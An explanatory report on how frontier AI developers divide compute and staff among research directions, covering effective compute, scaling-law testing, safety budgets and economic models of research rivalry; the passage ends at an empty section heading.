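# How frontier AI developers choose research directions, and what algorithmic progress does to competition between them

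## What developers compete with: compute, algorithms and data

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Its main product is the large language model, a program that predicts text and, with further training, can answer questions, write code and operate other software. Building one requires compute (the arithmetic that chips perform during training), algorithms (the methods that turn this arithmetic into a capable model) and data (the text and tasks on which the model trains). A developer with enough money can buy chips, but it mostly has to find better methods and data itself or pick them up from others. Every frontier developer therefore runs a research programme and has to decide what to research.

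### Who the developers are

In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead on most tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs each new model through the same tests, publishes an Intelligence Index that weights knowledge work, coding, science and general questions equally. The ranking that accompanied its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on 18 November placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google had rejoined the leading group only seven weeks earlier.

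Meta and xAI come behind them. Gândul's *Cele mai mari companii din domeniul A.I. se pregătesc de testul suprem* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has merged with his rocket company SpaceX. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Tencent and Xiaomi also have models in the public rankings. Several of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. On 27 October, the best model that Artificial Analysis classed as open-weight was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. It scored 46, while the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

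TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site, give the list prices below. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers charge separately for input and output tokens.

| Developer | Country | Recent model | US dollars per million tokens (read / written) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 / 40 |
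| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 / 40 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Neon | 3 / 15 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder | 4 / 20 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | 1.50 / 4.50 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 / 10 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 1.40 / 4.40 |

### What they compete for

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that no leading developer has defined what winning would mean, and a developer that wins one possible prize may not win the others. Even rankings of capability depend on the measure used. Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the week to 22 November. According to IT之家, Arena's overall top ten included no OpenAI model that week, while Artificial Analysis ranked one first.

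Prices are also harder to compare than the table suggests, because models differ in how much text they produce to reach an answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, introduced in September, wrote about 62,000 tokens per test task, against 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Argon's tokens were cheaper, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the cost of a task at $3.98 on Argon, at Google's standard price, and $3.26 on Astra. Only a 50% launch discount made Argon cheaper per task. Price competition had intensified in July, when Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all undercut OpenAI and Anthropic within eight days. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* took this as a sign that six or more frontier developers might share the market instead of two or three.

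Business customers have become more willing to switch developers. Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses by the spring of 2026, thanks to its coding tool, and many corporate technology teams now avoid long commitments to any one model, according to executives whom Newsbeast's *Το ατελείωτο «Game of Thrones» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* cites via the news site Axios. Developers can therefore gain revenue quickly from a technical lead, but they can also lose it quickly. They also compete for researchers, though they disclose little about it, and US immigration rules affect whom they can hire. A White House proclamation put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, and the Labor Department later suspended green-card filings by Microsoft and other employers, according to IBTimes Australia.

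A White House proclamation imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, and the Labor Department later suspended green-card filings by Microsoft and other employers, IBTimes Australia reports.

### How a language model is made

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its early predictions are close to random. After each batch of text, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.

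Researchers track this stage by the pre-training loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average (with natural logarithms), so a model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better for both measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, and that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that this one simple process produces.

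Compute in pre-training is the number of operations in the run, which grows with the product of the model's parameter count and the amount of text. The data have changed a great deal since 2019, when a standard public collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet and used trained classifiers to pick out the documents that help a model most (Patel and Han, 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*). Algorithms include the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser, and the division of a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. Researchers have obtained better models from the same compute by changing that division, which requires no new invention.

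The second stage, post-training, turns the raw predictor into a usable assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is trained to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human judgements or from a check on whether an answer is right. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models* explains that human feedback works better for messy problems, while checkable answers allow training at larger scale. The data at this stage are environments, which are tasks paired with a way to score attempts. Developers use compute both to generate attempts and to learn from them, and the algorithms determine how scores change the model's parameters.

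Post-training can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence of this, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3's is 0.902. On Anthropic's internal capability index, the three score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three, 0.876, but scores only 137. Reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which also use extra computation on each answer.

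*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from similar data that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that pre-training progress has since sped up, with OpenAI's loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. OpenAI measured that loss on a small set of held-out text, so the size of the speedup is uncertain. If the pattern is real, the stage of training where research yields the most progress has shifted within a few years.

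### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He included models that advanced the frontier, and said people tend to overestimate the compute involved. Nobody outside the company can check the claim, but it is consistent with the general point that it is hard to judge a model from its training compute without knowing the methods and data used.

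Suppose a developer finds a method that reaches the same capability with half the training compute. The compute efficiency gain is the compute needed under the old method divided by the compute needed under the new one, here 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method doubles what a developer can do with a given budget, a rival using the old method would need 200 units to match the developer's 100. Independent gains multiply, so if the developer added another method with a gain of 1.5, the rival would need 300.

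Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses these definitions but notes their limitations. The calculation assumes the same gain at every scale, whereas some innovations save proportionally more in larger training runs. Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also make gains look larger than they are. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from with about 3% of the compute, but this apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute spent on the stronger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but does not by itself let a developer surpass the best model already available to learn from.

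Some valuable methods score very low on this measure. Patel and Han argue that much work on model design has mainly served to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. A technique that prevents this may save little compute in a small run but make a large one possible.

### Telling algorithms, data and hardware apart

When chips improve, a developer can buy more compute with the same money, say 130 units instead of 100, but each unit achieves only what it did before. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips known as TPUs than in the previous quarter, while the compute they supplied doubled because the mix shifted to more powerful chips. Such hardware gains are separate from algorithmic progress, which is an improvement in methods that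 lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Measuring compute in FLOP keeps the two apart because the number of operations doesn't depend on what they cost.

The contribution of data is much harder to separate out. Most published estimates start with a list of released models, along with each model's release date, measured capability and estimated training compute. Analysts then calculate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability has fallen, and most studies find that it falls several-fold a year. But a new model usually combines new methods with new data, and its developer seldom discloses enough to separate their effects. These studies therefore measure the combined effect, or software progress. Many people call this "algorithmic progress", which Epoch AI considers probably a misnomer.

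Patel and Han avoided this problem by training the models themselves. They took a published training recipe and a public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Loss on a fixed text would have been a poor measure because the training data differed between models. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data accounted for an efficiency gain of 12.0 and better recipes for 3.7. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

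The experiment shows that "algorithmic progress" can come mostly from better data, though the ratio may not carry over to the frontier. The runs used one ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful data selection may help them more than it helps large ones. The study also used only public recipes and covered only pre-training.

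### Research directions and portfolios

A research direction is a line of work that could improve models. Some directions change the network's architecture. A mixture-of-experts design uses only part of the network for each token, so developers can add parameters without a matching rise in computation. Sparse attention reduces computation by relating each token to only some of the others. Work on data includes improving filtering, using existing models to generate synthetic training text, and building reinforcement-learning environments. Developers also pursue safety research and the automation of research itself.

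A few researchers doubt the whole approach. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models largely memorise and retrieve. The computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li advocates "large world models" that can reason about physical space. Mint's *The next AI race won't be about the smartest model* contrasts their views with an industry whose members readily copy each other's capabilities.

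A research portfolio is how a developer divides compute, staff and time among research directions. Anthropic announced a change to its own on 30 November 2026, eleven days after listing on the Nasdaq. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for part of the delay. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion, but moving engineers to safety work still left fewer to improve capabilities.

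A developer cannot fund every research direction, and a breakthrough in the one it chooses can help a larger rival more than itself. In the earlier example, a method that doubles efficiency lets a developer with 100 units of compute match a rival that has 200. Once the rival learns the method, its 200 units are worth 400. The ratio between the two is the same as at the start, but the rival's lead in effective compute has doubled from 100 units to 200. If the method works better at larger scale, the ratio widens too, and the discoverer ends up further behind than if it had found nothing.

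## How a developer divides its research budget and picks directions

By the best available estimates, developers spend most of their research compute on experiments rather than on the final training runs that produce released models. Experiment compute here means everything except those final runs, including the long series of experiments that comes before them, the generation of synthetic data, and the training of models that developers decide not to release.

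### Where the compute goes

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column below shows the paper's totals multiplied by its shares.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
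| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's figures are an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs themselves. They divided the number of operations in each run by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiplied by the hourly rental price. They assumed the chip was Nvidia's H800, which can perform about 10^15 operations a second, that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of that speed, and that an hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then cost about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, with a range of $1.2 million to $5.6 million across their assumptions.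 Because developers pay for research months before the resulting model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, since the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside suppliers but not the hardware it owns. The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain, because Denain and Wu give chip utilisation during this stage as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The lower range would make the stage roughly three times as expensive.

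These are also shares of dollars, and the shares of computing operations could differ. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs took 10% of the money and used chips at 30% of their peak speed, while everything else used them at 15%, final runs would account for about 18% of the operations, which is still a minority.

If a follower can learn from the leaders what works, it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and it looks even weaker without Hailuo, because MiniMax's share of spending on final runs then drops to about Z.ai's level. Their estimates do support caution about headline training costs. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of the model's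 official training at about $5.6 million. Many people took this for the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek said in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

More recent figures are available for Anthropic, whose *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. A company files this document in the United States before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) took two of the rows below from the filing and estimated the other two.

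| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, including infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |

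The figure for serving customers is Anthropic's entire cost of revenue, so serving took at most 27% of compute in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. On the press estimate, at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. That category is broader than research compute because it includes Anthropic employees' use of Claude for work. It also combines final training runs with experiments, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's 10% holds at Anthropic.

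Anthropic's later filings update its total compute and infrastructure costs but don't settle how they were split. These costs reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). They totaled $18.8 billion over the first nine months, more than half of all operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

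The other companies reveal less. AI took $16.4 billion of SpaceX's $19.6 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, but CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* notes that the company earns its AI revenue mainly by renting out data centres to developers such as Anthropic and Google. Its spending is therefore a poor guide to how much research xAI does. OpenAI submitted its IPO papers confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported, and now aims to list in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The best recent figure for its research spending comes from Financial Times reporting, summarised by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about $19 billion of it on research and development. That $19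 billion includes salaries and other costs as well as compute, so comparing it with the $5 billion of 2024 does not show that research compute nearly quadrupled.

Anthropic's filing shows that research competes with customers for compute. The company runs its compute as one pool, and it attributes its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Research and customers therefore draw on a nearly fixed supply at any given moment, and the filing says that customer demand exceeds it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If it could have sold more at anything like that rate, each dollar of compute it kept for research cost it several dollars of immediate sales. This is an upper-end guess, because additional customers might well have paid less than the average, but it still suggests that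 Anthropic values research highly. In the third quarter, the company added $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, and it returned to an operating loss.

### From proposal to final run

Developers seldom describe in detail how an idea gets into a final run, but their technical reports and the wider literature point to a common sequence:

1. A researcher proposes a change, such as a new optimiser, and states what it should improve.
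2. The team trains two small models that differ only in this change and compares their losses. Researchers call this an ablation.
3. If the change helps, the team repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, each of them perhaps ten times as expensive as the one before.
4. The team fits one curve to the results with the change and another to the results without it, and extends both to the size of the final run.
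5. Research leaders choose which surviving changes to adopt. They need to test the changes together first, because two that help separately can interfere with each other.

The curves in the fourth step are scaling laws. A common form is

L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

where L is the loss, C is training compute, c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, and a and b are numbers fitted to the experiments. Comparing the two curves at the same loss gives the compute efficiency gain.

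OpenAI used this method to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss from runs that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). DeepSeek's V3 report gives an example of the third step with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several coming tokens instead of one. The team tested the technique in a model with about 16 billion parameters and then in one with about 229 billion before using it in the final model, which has 671 billion.

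But small tests have misled developers on some important questions. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the developer should increase both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed the difference partly to the small size of the earlier models and partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly the optimiser adjusts the parameters as training goes on. The earlier team had not adapted this schedule to the length of each run. By then, developers had already trained several very large models on too little text.

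Another common problem is a weak baseline. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the standard one they compare it with. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues retested ten optimisers and tuned them all with equal care. The best new ones were about 1.4 times as efficient as the standard one in models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as efficient in models with 1.2 billion. A developer that tested only the smaller models would have greatly overestimated the gain in the larger ones.

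Tests on small models can also make a good idea look bad. The GPT-4 report describes a task that requires judging past decisions without being swayed by how they turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted failure.

A made-up example shows how much the quality of the tests matters. Suppose a final run uses 30 units of compute. An idea has a 10% chance of adding 30 units of effective compute to the run and a 90% chance of wasting 10.

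| Policy | Calculation | Expected value in units |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the idea untested | 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 10 | −6.0 |
| Run a perfect test that costs 0.3 | 0.1 × 30 − 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Run a test that costs 0.3 and passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones | 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Run the same imperfect test, then a second, equally accurate one that costs 1 | 0.1 × 0.8² × 30 − 0.9 × 0.2² × 10 − 0.3 − 0.26 | 1.0 |

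The imperfect test judges most ideas correctly, but it loses almost nine tenths of the value of perfect testing. Bad ideas are so common that they outnumber good ones even among those that pass. Of all ideas, 18% are bad and pass, while only 8% are good and pass. If the test passed 24% of bad ideas instead of 20%, running it and trusting the result would have negative value.

This is why it makes sense to test ideas at increasing scale. Each second test uses 1 unit, but only 26% of ideas reach it, so it adds just 0.26 units to the average spending per idea. In this example, the second test would be worthwhile even if it used up to 3.7 units, about an eighth of what the final run uses. The calculation assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. If the second test repeated every error of the first, it would use up budget with no benefit, and the value would fall to 0.04. This can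 happen when a larger test uses the same badly tuned baseline.

The example also suggests why final runs take such a small share of research budgets. A developer that put 100 such ideas through both stages would use 56 units on tests, almost twice as many as on the final run. It would adopt about ten of the ideas, and three or four of those would be duds.

Ideas whose benefits appear only at large scale are at a disadvantage under this system. The idea in the example is worth 3 units before accounting for testing, so if even a perfect test required a tenth of a final run, the developer would only break even. Riskier projects have a further disadvantage. A 1% chance of adding 300 units has the same expected benefit as a 10% chance of adding 30, but a researcher pursuing ideas with a 1% chance would typically fail dozens of times before succeeding once. The developer has to decide how many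 of these projects to support and for how long.

### Who decides

OpenAI makes this decision at several levels. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in an October 2025 interview that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, then head of applications, settled the balance between research and products. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the head of research, then divided the research share, and a small operations team moved chips between projects as work finished. Chen told the journalist Ashlee Vance in a podcast interview later that year that he and Pachocki reviewed and ranked about 300 projects every month or two. He saw the resulting allocation of compute as a way to tell researchers what the company's priorities were.

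Google used to divide its computing power very differently. David Luan, who held senior positions at OpenAI and then at Google, recalled in a 2024 interview on the podcast *Latent Space* that researchers at Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI laboratories, received credits with which to obtain chips. The system was good at keeping many small projects alive, but training a very large model was very hard to organise because it meant persuading many colleagues to give up their credits. OpenAI's leaders could put a large block of compute behind one project, and Luan thought this helped explain why OpenAI built large language models first.

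Google merged its Brain and DeepMind laboratories in April 2023. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has said he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company should pool the people and compute it had spread across separate language-model projects. The merged laboratory still claims to explore widely. Its head, Demis Hassabis, said on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that about half of its effort went into scaling and half into innovation. He didn't say whether "effort" meant compute or people. The difference matters because a hundred researchers running small experiments can use less compute than ten preparing a flagship model.

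Meta separated exploratory research from the training of its flagship models. Under a reorganisation that its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in August 2025, a small group called TBD Lab does the training. FAIR, the company's older laboratory for fundamental research, was to supply ideas that TBD Lab could use in its larger training runs. Two months later Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, left soon afterwards to start a company. A separate lab gives exploratory researchers a place of their own, but it also makes them easy to identify when the company wants to save money.

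Less is known about who decides at Anthropic. CNN Chile reports from the company's filing that it assigns compute to wherever it is most productive. The filing doesn't explain how Anthropic compares the productivity of compute used for an experiment with that of compute used to serve a paying customer, and Tom's Hardware notes that it omits how the company decides the split between training, research and serving. The filing is clearer about research direction. Mowshowitz's first reading of the core business plan, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), is that it is a bet on using AI to automate AI research.

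Some researchers who have left these companies say that the main research programme leaves little room for other research. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI who had worked on its reasoning models, left in January 2026 and said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. The following month, the Financial Times reported, citing current and former employees, that OpenAI had turned down requests for compute from researchers outside its main language-model programme or granted them too little to test their ideas. According to the newspaper, Tworek had asked for more resources to work on models that keep learning after training, but Pachocki disagreed with his approach and thought OpenAI's existing line of work was more promising.

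Chen rejected the newspaper's account. He said long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment and included hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves.

Both sides could be right, because neither defined its terms. An experiment on how to scale up reinforcement learning for the next language model is foundational research in one sense, but it doesn't help someone who wants to replace language models. Epoch AI found that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs, but this doesn't show which side is right, because the 90% includes a great deal of preparation for those runs. To judge Tworek's complaint, outsiders would need to know how much compute went to projects that OpenAI's main programme would not use even if they succeeded, and OpenAI has not published such a figure.

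The dispute with Pachocki is also partly an ordinary scientific disagreement. If he was right that the existing approach was more promising, moving compute to it was good management. But a lab that refuses to fund an alternative learns very little about whether that decision was correct.

### Safety research as a budget item

Safety research competes for the same compute and staff, but it is harder to rank against other projects. A method for detecting deception in a model may add no effective compute, in which case its expected value in the worked example above would be negative, however small the project. Developers therefore need another basis for funding it, such as a rule that they will not release a model until certain work is complete, or a share of the budget reserved for safety.

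OpenAI tried the second approach. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had already secured, over the next four years. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get compute and that safety had become secondary to products. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

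The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in mid-2023, and OpenAI's total kept growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its capacity had grown at that rate, the compute pledged to safety research, even if delivered in full, would have been under 7% of the total after one year and about 0.7% after three. The real share would be smaller still, because chips deliver more operations per dollar over time.

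A promise of this kind is worth more if outsiders can check it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, proposes tracking three things, including the allocation of compute. Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such measurements from inside the company. But they will have trouble defining safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, grew largely out of safety research and then became one of the main techniques for making language models useful enough to sell. A developer could count such work as either safety or commercial research.

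Anthropic's recent decisions show how quickly priorities can change. Mowshowitz thought that in its October filing the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and said it would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. When Anthropic listed in November, Amodei said its staff would have to devote more of their talent to "double- and triple-checking" that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Later that month he announced the pre-training delay and the staff transfers, without waiting for any rival to do the same.

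That was a larger sacrifice than the filing had led Mowshowitz to expect, but its size is hard to judge. Anthropic gave numbers only for staff, and a company can move a hundred employees to safety while most of its chips keep doing what they did before. Postponing a pre-training run also frees compute, and since Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, some of that compute may have gone into finding better methods for the postponed model.

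## How rivalry changes which directions firms choose

A developer without rivals could rank research directions by expected gain and fund them in that order until its compute ran out. If it has rivals, the value of a direction also depends on who else is pursuing it. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1980s, usually with patents or drug companies in mind. They disagree on whether competition produces too little variety in research, largely because they make different assumptions about ties, speed and copying.

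### Two labs and two directions

Suppose two labs are competing for a prize worth 100, and each has enough compute for one research direction. Direction A has a 50% chance of working and direction B, independently, has a 30% chance. If a direction works, every lab pursuing it succeeds. A lone winner takes the whole prize, and two winners split it.

| Choice | First lab expects | Second lab expects | Total | Chance that someone succeeds |
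|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| First on A, second on B | 42.5 | 22.5 | 65 | 65% |
| Both on B | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30% |

In the middle row, the lab on B succeeds 30% of the time. Half of those times A has failed and the lab gets 100. The other half A has also succeeded and it gets 50, so its expected payoff is 0.3 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50) = 22.5. It would expect 25 on A, so it moves. The move raises its expected payoff by 2.5 and lowers its rival's by 17.5, and the chance that anyone finds the answer falls from 65% to 50%.

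Putting one lab on B helps society if B has any chance of success. But a lab will choose B over joining its rival on A only if that chance is above one third. Rivalry therefore keeps labs from pursuing directions below that threshold, including some well worth trying.

It also produces duplicates. If both labs work on A, they make the same discovery half the time, whereas if they split up, both directions work 15% of the time. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, found excessive duplication in markets that reward only the winner and give it the full social value of its discovery. They also found that such markets encourage too many discoveries and too wide a spread in their quality. One reason for the spread is that the winner collects the full value of its result, while society gains only its improvement over the runner-up's, so a long shot can be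 worth more to a lab than to society.

In the winner-take-all model in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986), neither firms nor society cares about correlation between projects for its own sake. The gap between the risk firms take and the risk society would want depends on how skewed the possible results are, for example whether a project offers a small chance of a very large success.

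Correlation matters in the two-lab example, but the labs don't always want more of it than is best for society. If B also had a 50% chance of success, at least one of two labs pursuing different directions would succeed 75% of the time, and each lab would expect 37.5 instead of 25. The labs' interests conflict with society's only when B is clearly less likely to succeed, as an unproven alternative often is.

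### Crowding and haste

Firms also choose between different problems, each with its own prize. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) study how a fixed number of researchers divide themselves among such problems. They assume that firms capture the full social value of whatever they discover, so any inefficiency must have another cause. They also assume that doubling the researchers on a problem less than doubles the chance of solving it.

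If m researchers work on a problem worth z and solve it with probability P(m), each expects to earn P(m)z/m. Researchers move between problems until this average is the same for every problem. An efficient allocation would equalise P′(m)z, the expected value added by the last researcher to join. The average is higher than this because a newcomer gains partly by reducing the other researchers' chances of winning. Under the standard assumptions about patent races, the gap grows with the number of researchers on a problem, so too many work on the most attractive problems and too few on the rest.

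Their smallest example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period, a researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. If there is only one period, society does equally well whether both work on the better problem or they split up. With two periods, splitting up at first is slightly better for society (2.55 against 2.50 on average), because they can work on the better problem later if it remains unsolved. But a researcher who expects the other to start on the better problem earns 1.25 on average by doing the same and only 0.90 by starting on the lesser problem.

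Firms therefore solve good problems too soon and mediocre ones too late. Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly calculate that a better allocation of researchers could bring a gain of up to about 20% if researchers cannot change problems. They think the losses can be much larger when researchers do move, because each discovery forces the many who were beaten to it to start again on another problem. Patents don't solve this, because they give a firm rights to a solution and not to an open problem.

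The attractive problems need not be the most important ones, because Hopenhayn and Squintani define them by return on effort, and so include easy problems with modest payoffs. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) gives two reasons why firms choose inefficient directions. Firms race for easy but less valuable projects, and they take on difficult inventions because they can keep more of the value.

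Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020) describe a simple version of the race in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*. A valuable invention takes a year, a lesser one is available at once, and whichever arrives first makes the other worthless. If N firms all work on the valuable invention, each expects 1/N of its discounted value. If N is so large that this share is worth less than the lesser invention, any one firm would do better to switch.

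Suppose the two labs could also ship a quick fix, worth 30, that would leave no demand for A or B. A lab with no rival would ignore it, because A alone is worth 50. When both labs pursue A, each expects only 25, so each is tempted to ship the quick fix first. If both ship it, they split the 30 and get 15 each.

A richer prize can make this worse by attracting more firms. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, estimated the effect from drug companies' choices in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly before large government subsidies. They calculated that in an efficient allocation 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines, which were slower to develop than treatments but more valuable. They attributed only a small part of that gap, 10.2%, to racing alone. The rest arose because companies expected to keep only part of a vaccine's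 social value. The estimate depends on a structural model, and drug development differs from AI in many ways, but it suggests that firms' inability to capture the full value of their innovations can distort their choices more than racing does.

### Research that pays off later

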